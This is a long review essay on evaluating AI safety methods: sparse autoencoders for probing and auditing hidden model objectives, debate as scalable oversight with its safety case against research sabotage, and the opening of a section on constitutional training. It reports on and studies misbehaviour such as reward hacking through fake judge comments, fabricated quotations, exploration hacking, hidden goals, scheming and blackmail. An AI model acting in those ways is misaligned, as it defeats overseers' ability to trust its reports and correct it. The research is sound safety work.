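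With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a sparse autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because a large dataset is enough to train an ordinary probe well. They therefore made the task harder in four ways: they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, mislabeled up to half the examples, or changed the kind of text between training and testing. Sparse autoencoders gave no overall advantage in any of the four.

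A dictionary item for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. The item responded to something narrower than its label suggested, which nobody would have discovered by reading English examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a weak baseline can make a method look successful. Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders when a probe could use each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text. On 60 of the datasets, this approach raised sparse autoencoders' share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes could use only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the researchers added a baseline that could also use the whole text.

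Researchers tested probing with eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, a period when reported reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, one of the field's own measures, kept improving. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant, so more than a year of reported progress had produced little detectable improvement on this task.

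The study shares two authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, with the DeepMind study, so the two aren't fully independent. But its wide range of datasets makes it unlikely that the DeepMind team simply picked an unsuitable task. Smith and colleagues also mention tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes again beat sparse autoencoders, this time at detecting deceptive behaviour. One of the founding papers had opened with a worry about such behaviour.

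### Steering and the quality of labels

Steering tests whether changing an item changes what the model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models include a chosen concept in their answers. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. A low rating on any of these sharply lowered the overall score. *AxBench* also tested how well most of the methods detected a concept in text.

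The 500 concepts for each task came from existing labels for Gemma Scope items. One baseline, difference in means, subtracts the model's average activity on text without the concept from its average activity on text with it. Another, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Detecting a concept (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
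| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, item chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, item chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Sparse autoencoders did badly at both detection and steering. Linear probes were excellent at detection but even worse at steering. Choosing a dictionary item using labelled examples rather than its existing label raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many of the dictionaries contained a suitable item under a poor label. Wu and colleagues also thought poor labels explained part of the result.

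In a follow-up, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched Gemma Scope items with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each item. On several of the sites, sparse autoencoders then scored about as well as LoRA had in the earlier study, although prompting still did better.

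This is a partial rebuttal, because Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with LoRA scores that Wu and colleagues had measured on different concepts. Prompting also improved on the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with dictionary items as controlled damage to a model, and think it is more useful for checking what an item means than for running a product. Still, their work shows that a bad score can be due as much to the labels as to the dictionary.

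### Whether dictionaries find a model's real features

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so nobody can check a sparse autoencoder's dictionary against them directly. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time to produce artificial activations. They then trained four leading sparse autoencoder designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

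In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

Both figures can be true because some features are much more common than others. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the rarest appear about three times in a million samples. A dictionary can therefore describe much of the activity while missing most of the features. This is a serious limitation for safety, because the behaviour people most want to catch may be rare.

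Sparse autoencoders can sometimes recover features. When every feature in the artificial data was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance. Reconstruction quality therefore did not indicate whether a design had recovered the features. These results may not apply to real models, which differ from the artificial data, where features occurred independently.

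Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on real models while restricting what the dictionaries could learn. In one version, each item's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The restricted dictionaries scored nearly as well as ordinary ones.

| Measure | Fully trained | Kept close to random directions |
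|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict when items activate | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one item | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is less damaging than it appears, because an item whose similarity to its starting direction stays at 0.8 can still learn a lot. It could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that direction, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to roughly 0.6. Performance at detecting a concept with one item hardly fell, and in one setting the two versions tied at 0.70. The detection test therefore provides little evidence that a dictionary has learned the right directions, since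 a dictionary with tens of thousands of items is likely to contain one that fits by chance.

Interpretability scores can also mislead when they are based on a random sample of dictionary items. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose 99,000 items in a dictionary each respond to one particular pair of words, while another 1,000 items that nobody can interpret account for nearly all the reconstruction. A researcher who samples items at random would find about 99% of them clear. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to items that are active more often.

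By 2025 the field had collected many of its tests in a standard suite called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether the suite can distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. Two of the suite's tests resemble practical uses. The first measures how well a dictionary can remove a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. The second measures whether switching off the items for one concept leaves related concepts intact. At some settings, both tests gave dictionaries lower scores the longer they were trained. On artificial data, the first test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 imperfect ones.

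A test based on a practical task can therefore still be a poor one. Apart from reconstruction, the most reliable test Chanin examined was a version of probing based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, but even it was poor at distinguishing close variants of one design. Of 34 measures, only seven could reliably distinguish four such variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This helps explain why researchers kept using reconstruction, which gives consistent results even though it may measure the wrong thing.

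Chanin also cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their items. If so, whether an auditor finds an item for a dangerous behaviour may depend partly on the random starting point.

### What sparse autoencoders have helped people find

Most of these tests use concepts that people have already named and collected examples of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such tests miss the technique's main strength, which is finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without them.

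The most ambitious demonstration is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), in which four teams of researchers tried to discover a model's hidden goal. That hidden goal was to exploit errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Three teams found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not.

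The game is closer to the original worry about deception than any probing test, because the investigators had to find the problem before they could describe it. But it didn't compare teams that differed only in whether they had sparse autoencoders, and the successful teams could also find clues in the training documents. Sparse autoencoders can clearly contribute to such an investigation, but the game doesn't show how much they add.

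Debugging datasets is a more modest success that several groups have reported. When the DeepMind team looked for the autoencoder features that best separated its harmful and harmless examples, it found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected the problem and doubted that it would have noticed it with linear probes alone.

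Similarly, a dictionary item for punctuation led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI text usually ended with a full stop and the human text with a space. Another item seemed inconsistent with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from about 25% of the labels.

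In both cases the researchers later found the same problem with an ordinary linear probe. To explain the punctuation result, for example, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at what activated it most. So sparse autoencoders were not strictly necessary, but the researchers had found the problems with them first, and public websites already offered labels for the autoencoders' items. A dictionary can also show several patterns separately, while a single probe combines them. A fair test of the two methods would measure how long each takes to find a problem as well as whether it can.

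Researchers have also made unexpected discoveries about models. The DeepMind team credits sparse autoencoders with helping to reveal the signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, and cites signs that models plan ahead as another example. On a task with a known target, one study found that switching off dictionary items worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples were scarce. The DeepMind team accepted that result but considered such tasks rather niche.

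Developers now use these tools to audit models before release. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, for example, examines models such as Claude Opus 4.5 with a mix of dictionary items, probes and steering. In the team's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the decisive method was a simple form of steering.

*AuditBench* (February 2026) makes it easier to measure how well different tools uncover hidden behaviours in a model. It provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An automated investigator then tries to discover it with different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only send the model varied prompts and read its answers. That result covers internal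 tools as a group, so sparse autoencoders could be better or worse than the average.

### How far evaluation was distorted

The field's own measures distorted evaluation, mainly by making newer designs look more useful. Researchers justified much of the work by its promise for safety, but tracked it with scores that nobody had connected to any safety task. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on an outside task, they found no significant improvement. On the artificial data, a dictionary that found 7% of the features could explain as much variance as one that found 43%.

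Researchers would have needed some indirect measures even if they had started from a well-defined danger, because any method for finding unknown features lacks an answer key. But the simplest outside tests did not require one. Linear probes and labelled datasets existed before 2023, and researchers began to find shortcomings in the first Gemma Scope dictionaries within months of their release. More groups could have compared early dictionaries with ordinary probes before working on a series of improved designs.

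Researchers can test a method early without abandoning it if it fails. Early tests might have led people to give up on sparse autoencoders too soon, since better labels later improved some of the poor steering results. But later designs hardly improved the probing results.

The distortion was also limited. The DeepMind team complained that it couldn't tell what lower reconstruction error meant, which is different from claiming that lower error made a model safer. Researchers who had put much work into the technique published some of the strongest evidence against it. There is little sign that they redefined deception or harmful intent to make sparse autoencoders look better.

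The old measures remain common. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train dictionaries, reports better reconstruction at matched sparsity. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also plots reconstruction quality against sparsity, but notes that explained variance doesn't capture how errors affect the model's performance. These scores are useful for finding faults in training, but they become misleading when researchers treat a small gain as progress towards a tool that catches dangerous behaviour.

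The evidence is weakest on discovery, where the argument for using sparse autoencoders is strongest. One informative experiment would have the same investigator search the same models for planted behaviours, with and without a sparse autoencoder, for the same amount of time. The investigator should have no access to training documents that reveal the answer. A third condition should use a dictionary of random directions, to check that any benefit comes from what the sparse autoencoder has learned. If the investigator found more planted behaviours with the learned dictionary than in the other two conditions, the sparse autoencoder would have passed a test close to its original purpose.

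The experiment would need a fairly large number of models. Suppose an investigator succeeds about half the time and examines each of 56 models once under each condition. If we treat the results as independent, a difference of less than about 19 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Comparing the conditions model by model would make the test more sensitive.

A second experiment could measure how much each design from 2023 and 2024 helps an investigator find hidden behaviour. If dictionaries with better reconstruction also led to more discoveries, reconstruction would have been a reasonable guide to the technique's main use, even though it was a poor guide to probing. If the two were unrelated, researchers would have strong evidence that their years of work on reconstruction were misdirected.

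## Debate: was the danger redefined to fit the technique?

Debate started from a clearer problem than sparse autoencoders did. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) noted that training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour can fail "if the task is too complicated for a human to directly judge". Seven years later, the most detailed safety argument for debate covered a much narrower danger, an AI system that sabotages research in a setting where no single mistake does much damage. Researchers might have narrowed the problem to make progress on part of it, or to fit what debate could handle.

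### How the game works

Two copies of an AI system each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. After training, people can use the answers without running the debates.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument and never hears most of the other arguments about either place. But if both debaters are good, each has picked the strongest reply at every step, so the result is evidence of how a complete argument would have ended. Similarly, an amateur who can't judge the moves in a Go game between two professionals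 can still learn from the result which player is probably stronger.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they wrote that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### What debate can do in theory

To show how much a weak judge might achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a fast algorithm, *H*, that reads a debate and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. Without any help, *H* can only settle questions that it can answer itself. If an AI system proposes a solution, *H* can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. Debate goes further because an opponent can reply. With perfect play, Alice wins a debate about a question *q* if

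∃*x₀* ∀*x₁* ∃*x₂* … *H*(*q*, *x₀*, *x₁*, *x₂*, …) = 1

Alice has an opening statement, and a reply to whatever Bob says at each turn, that guarantee *H* finally rules in her favour.

Irving and colleagues proved that perfect play in such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The class includes finding the best move in board games with a reasonable limit on the number of moves.

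The paper illustrates the theorem by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. At each step, Alice must divide her claim between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong.

| Range | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice divides her claim | Bob challenges |
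|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves must add up to seven, so at least one of them is always wrong. Four steps are enough to check 16 numbers, and about 20 steps are enough for a million.

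Bob wins because he knows the true count for every range. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect practical systems to reach this limit.

### The pixel experiment

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters could see the whole image. One argued for the true digit, and the other argued for a false digit it had to choose in advance. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, an image classifier that could see only the revealed pixels.

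Given six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the judge sided with the honest debater for 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits when the pixels were random but only between two in the debates. When the judge could choose any digit and the liar didn't have to commit to one, accuracy with six pixels was 74.4%. That is still a clear gain, though the debaters could not lie about the pixels themselves.

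The experiment also changed the problem. Irving and colleagues wanted to know whether people could supervise systems that reason better than they do, but in 2018 AI systems were mostly weaker than people. They therefore gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, using an advantage in knowledge as a substitute for an advantage in reasoning. They stated this openly, and many later experiments used the same substitute.

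### What the 2018 paper defined and what it left open

Irving and colleagues described three levels of task difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They can't demonstrate others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can judge the result. Debate was meant for the hardest level, where people can't judge the result either because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

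The problem already had a name, scalable oversight, from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano and Amodei had helped write. But researchers still define the term differently. Buhl and colleagues describe it as giving accurate feedback when human judges have limited skills and time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes it as supervising systems more intelligent than people. Someone with no time to check a long report by an AI system no more intelligent than they are has a scalable oversight problem under the first definition but not the second.

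Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand another technique, amplification. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, an AI system answers the parts, and training teaches the system to give the combined answer. The researchers considered debate and amplification roughly equivalent in theory.

It was unclear how much of the alignment problem amplification would solve. Some researchers later tried to map how different research agendas would reduce the risk from advanced AI, and used amplification as their main example because it had more published detail than most. They still couldn't say which parts of the problem it was supposed to address. It seemed to help with choosing a good training objective, but not necessarily with making a model pursue it. They also didn't know how a partial solution would fit into a full one.

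The 2018 debate paper has similar gaps. Irving and colleagues mention open "theoretical questions about the meaning of AI alignment" and admit they have no prior definition of honesty. They don't specify a system, a setting or a harm. But they list problems that debate would not solve, including inputs designed to fool a model, situations unlike those in training, and unsafe behaviour during training. They expect developers to need other methods as well.

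### When neither debater can find the flaw

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) was an early attempt to work out when debate leads to the truth. In its simplified model, debaters take turns revealing facts, and the judge draws the correct conclusion from whatever they have revealed. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater may reveal, an honest debater can reveal them all, and the judge will answer correctly.

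A shorter debate may be useless. Suppose the question is whether the number of heads among eleven hidden coins is odd, and each debater can reveal five. The coin left hidden decides the answer, so after ten true statements the judge still has only a 50% chance of being right.

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a more serious problem that had appeared in experiments with people. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks a question into parts so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. The honest debater then can't point to the lie, and debate's central claim fails.

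*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses another example about prime numbers, taken from Barnes. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob learns from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so he knows at least one range contains a factor. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Dividing the range exposed Alice's lie when she and Bob were counting primes up to 16, but here it protects her because Bob can't tell which ranges contain the factors.

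Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules to prevent this. In their version, Alice, the prover, still breaks the problem into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses a part to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error.

A debater gains very little from a flaw in her own argument that she can't find. Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one point.

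The new rules also defeat some honest arguments. Alice's argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts produce only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study produces at most a 4% doubt about the majority. If a conclusion needs 50 separate claims to be true, *ρ* is 50, and a 1% doubt about each claim could produce a 50% doubt about the conclusion.

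Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a stable argument can expect to win, and that an estimator can compete with a dishonest prover without much more computing power. If no stable argument exists, the rules reject even a true answer, which makes debate less useful but not less safe. The bound on the estimator's work grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each step. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion, so *q* has to stay small in practice. The proof also treats human judgement in the last round as correct.

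In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a revised version of their main theorem, explaining that the earlier definition of stability had made the original wrong. Three researchers who had joined the project found and fixed the error. Debate's proponents have worked for years on an obstacle that threatens their central claim, although Wentworth uses debate as his example of an easy topic.

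### Knowing more and thinking better

Many experiments on debate have used QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions about short stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer them. Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates between people. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debate helped judges more than *consultancy*, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong.

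Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2024 with language models as debaters, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements. Another study that year, led by Zachary Kenton, confirmed the benefit for reading comprehension but did not reproduce it on other tasks. When the debaters had no more information than the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

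*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) helps explain the difference. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small language model to win debates about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't read. On 433 test questions, the judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before training. The researchers also varied what the judge could read.

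| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arguments for one answer | 68% |
| Arguments for each answer separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Arguments for both answers together, written without seeing the other side | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the top and bottom rows came without either side replying to the other. Single-turn debates, which left no room for replies, were as useful to the judge as two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the judge's decisions, although debate's central claim is about refuting lies.

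One simple explanation is that the debaters have information the judge lacks. A debater with the right answer can usually quote a passage that supports it, while the opponent has nothing as good to quote. During training, the debating model came to quote almost twice as many words from the stories. A judge who could read the whole story would already have those passages, so a debater could help only by reasoning about them better than the judge.

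*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without hidden information. The judge saw a whole programming problem or visual puzzle and a proposed solution. One copy of a stronger model had written the solution and argued for it, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed. The score averages how well the judge recognises correct and incorrect solutions. The table shows how the score changed compared with consultancy, which had no critic.

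| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

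Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss model and found that it did its own checking in 67–82% of them when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

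These results favor debate more than the earlier ones did, because the judge had nothing left to look up. But nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases with or without further rebuttals, so a long exchange that narrows down to one checkable point, as in the prime-counting game, wasn't needed. Elasky and colleagues measured only the judge's verdicts, so longer debates could still help during training.

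Carro and colleagues tested human judges, the kind Irving and colleagues originally had in mind. They ran five experiments with 507 participants on little-known topics in science and technology. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

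Debate raised people's scores from below the 50% expected from guessing to slightly above it. Their scores started so low partly because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Groups did better when their votes were weighted, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

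### What happens during training

A judge that does well on finished debates might still do badly in training, where the debaters learn to exploit its mistakes. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics without an opponent, it learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included them. The judge's rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

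Training with a critic largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the known answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. It also kept accuracy near its peak, which would be useful on tasks where nobody knows the right answers and developers can't tell when to stop training.

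But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to manipulate the judge unless developers add restrictions like the word limit. In these experiments, refuting a lie was not reliably easier than telling one, and the researchers had to adjust the rules until honesty was the better strategy.

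They leave it to future work to find out whether debate reduces scheming or deception, and whether it works on tasks without checkable answers.

### The safety case and its four claims

The 2025 safety case by Buhl and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, answers the question that the mapmakers couldn't answer about amplification. Buhl and colleagues use debate to stop training from rewarding the wrong behaviour, and they aim for a system that behaves well on average over many actions. The danger is that an AI researcher might sabotage its work by reporting false results. They argue that the system is safe if four claims are true:

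1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because training continues.
4. The errors that remain are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Exploration hacking threatens the claim about training. A debater might hold back a strong objection so that training can't reinforce it, and progress may then level off before the system has learned to play well. Buhl and colleagues suggest several checks, but they don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. One check compares the debater with a trusted model that gets many attempts at each argument. If the trusted model finds much better arguments, the debater may be holding back.

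To argue that good play in a debate leads to correct answers, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, far too long to run in practice, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks people to judge every line. The safety case must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process would, and that the process's answers would mostly be true. The result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is meant to support the first claim. The second relies on human judgement, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest parts to get right.

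The last two claims require a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Buhl and colleagues take this idea from Paul Christiano and express it with two quantities. *ρ* is the most damage one decision can do (a different *ρ* from the one that measures stability), and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can correct it. The setting is low-stakes if *ρk* is small compared with everything at stake.

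Suppose (with invented numbers) that one bad decision costs at most $100 and developers retrain the system after every ten decisions. Then *ρk* is $1,000. If training always rewards the right behaviour, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with a fully aligned system, is at most about *ρk*√*T*, ignoring a constant factor. This limit is $1 million for a million decisions, or $1 per decision, and $10 million for 100 million decisions, or 10 cents per decision. The limit per decision falls because the system has had more time to learn from its mistakes.

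Errors that the judge can't detect add a further loss of *ρεT*, where *ε* is the error rate. If *ε* is 0.1%, this comes to another 10 cents per decision, and more training of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

Now suppose that a single decision could cost $10 billion. Even if developers retrained the system after every decision, *ρk* would be $10 billion, and the whole loss could occur before they could correct anything. The argument therefore gives no protection against a system that needs to act badly only once. Buhl and colleagues write that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition.

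### Avoiding a definition of scheming

Buhl and colleagues look for missed rewards so that they don't have to define scheming. For exploration hacking, this is an advantage, because researchers could in principle measure a missed reward regardless of why the system missed it.

Scheming also comes up elsewhere in the argument. To save time, developers would train an AI model to imitate human judges, and Buhl and colleagues worry that this model might scheme to misrepresent what people would say. They suggest testing whether it can deceive and whether it can reason about how to reach its own goals. Such a test requires some idea of what abilities a model needs in order to scheme. They also worry that a scheming system might save its errors for cases where the judge can't catch them. Here they assume that every error is as harmful as possible, so they don't need a definition.

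They therefore still include scheming in the danger. They replaced it with something easier to measure in one place, assumed the worst in another, and still depend on a rough idea of scheming when they discuss the imitation judge.

### Two ways to read the narrowing

There is good evidence that the technique influenced the choice of danger. Buhl and colleagues set out to find uses for debate. Debate training can at best limit how often a system is wrong, and they chose a setting where that is enough. They also define honesty as giving correct answers, and acknowledge that their checks might miss a paper whose claims are true but misleading.

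Debate's scope has narrowed most clearly on questions of values. Irving and colleagues opened their paper by saying that AI systems need to learn "complex human goals and preferences", and they asked for experiments on moral questions where judges are biased. The 2025 safety case by Buhl and colleagues excludes questions that involve value judgements, because they expect people to have less systematic bias on the questions that remain. This makes the argument easier to defend, but it leaves out much of what debate was originally for.

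Other features of the safety case suggest that the narrowing was honest. Buhl and colleagues discuss high-stakes settings at length and say which of their claims would fail there. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that debate would not solve the problem of situations unlike those in training, so its proponents did not discover this limit later and hide it. The safety case also assumes that every error is the worst possible one, which makes debate's task harder. If developers use AI systems to study alignment, false results could affect the safety of later systems, so research sabotage is a serious danger.

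Independent support for this choice of danger is limited. Irving helped write the original proposal, the prover-estimator paper and the safety case. Kutasov and colleagues, who work on constitutional training at Anthropic, also cite sabotage by AI models as a reason for their research. This suggests that debate's supporters didn't simply invent the danger, though it doesn't show that the low-stakes version is the right one to study.

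On balance, the proponents of debate chose a danger to suit the technique but did not misdescribe that danger. Readers of the safety case can find out what it leaves out. The experiments give more reason for concern. For years, much of the encouraging evidence came from debaters who knew more than the judge, whereas the problem was about systems that reason better than the judge. Irving and colleagues had said they were making this substitution and explained why they needed it. By 2024, language models were good enough to test the original problem more directly, and the benefits became much less consistent.

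### What would settle the question

One useful test would be to ask people with no stake in debate how an AI researcher could sabotage its work and how many bad actions each method would take, without telling them about the low-stakes condition. If they came up with 40 methods and 35 needed dozens of bad actions, the safety case would cover most of the danger. If 20 of the 40 needed only one or two, such as a single false result that many later projects rely on, the safety case would cover only the half that suits debate.

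Researchers could also run the experiments on moral questions that Irving and colleagues requested. The judges should be people who can see all the relevant information, and the debaters should be systems that reason better than the judges. To measure bias, the researchers would need some questions on which careful, well-informed people agree. They should compare debate with a single critique and with no help. If debate reduced bias, its proponents would have less reason to exclude values. If it didn't, the exclusion would reflect a limit of the technique, and claims about debate should mention that limit.

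The checks that Buhl and colleagues propose for exploration hacking need a blind test. One group would train some debaters to hide their best arguments and leave others alone, and a second group would use the checks to try to tell them apart. Even if the second group caught all of 20 planted cases, the checks could still miss up to about 14% of similar cases, at the 95% confidence level. A guarantee would need many more cases, or a theoretical reason to expect the checks to work on debaters that had learned to hold back without anyone training them to.

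## Constitutional training: what do lower rates of misbehaviour show?

Researchers have aimed constitutional training at new dangers over time, whereas debate's proponents narrowed the dangers they targeted. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used constitutional training to make a chatbot turn down harmful requests without being evasive. By 2026, the company was using a much altered version to stop AI agents from blackmailing people or sabotaging research. Misbehaviour in tests fell steeply, but the training may have improved behaviour only in situations that resemble the tests, or the model may have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them.

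### The 2022 method

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a language model trained only to be helpful, using human ratings, so it often went along with harmful requests. They wanted to make it harmless without asking people to label harmful answers.

The researchers first have the model correct itself. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers ask what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then ask for a new answer, and the model advises against hacking. They repeat this critique and revision several times, drawing a principle at random from the constitution each time. Finally, they train a language model on the revised answers.

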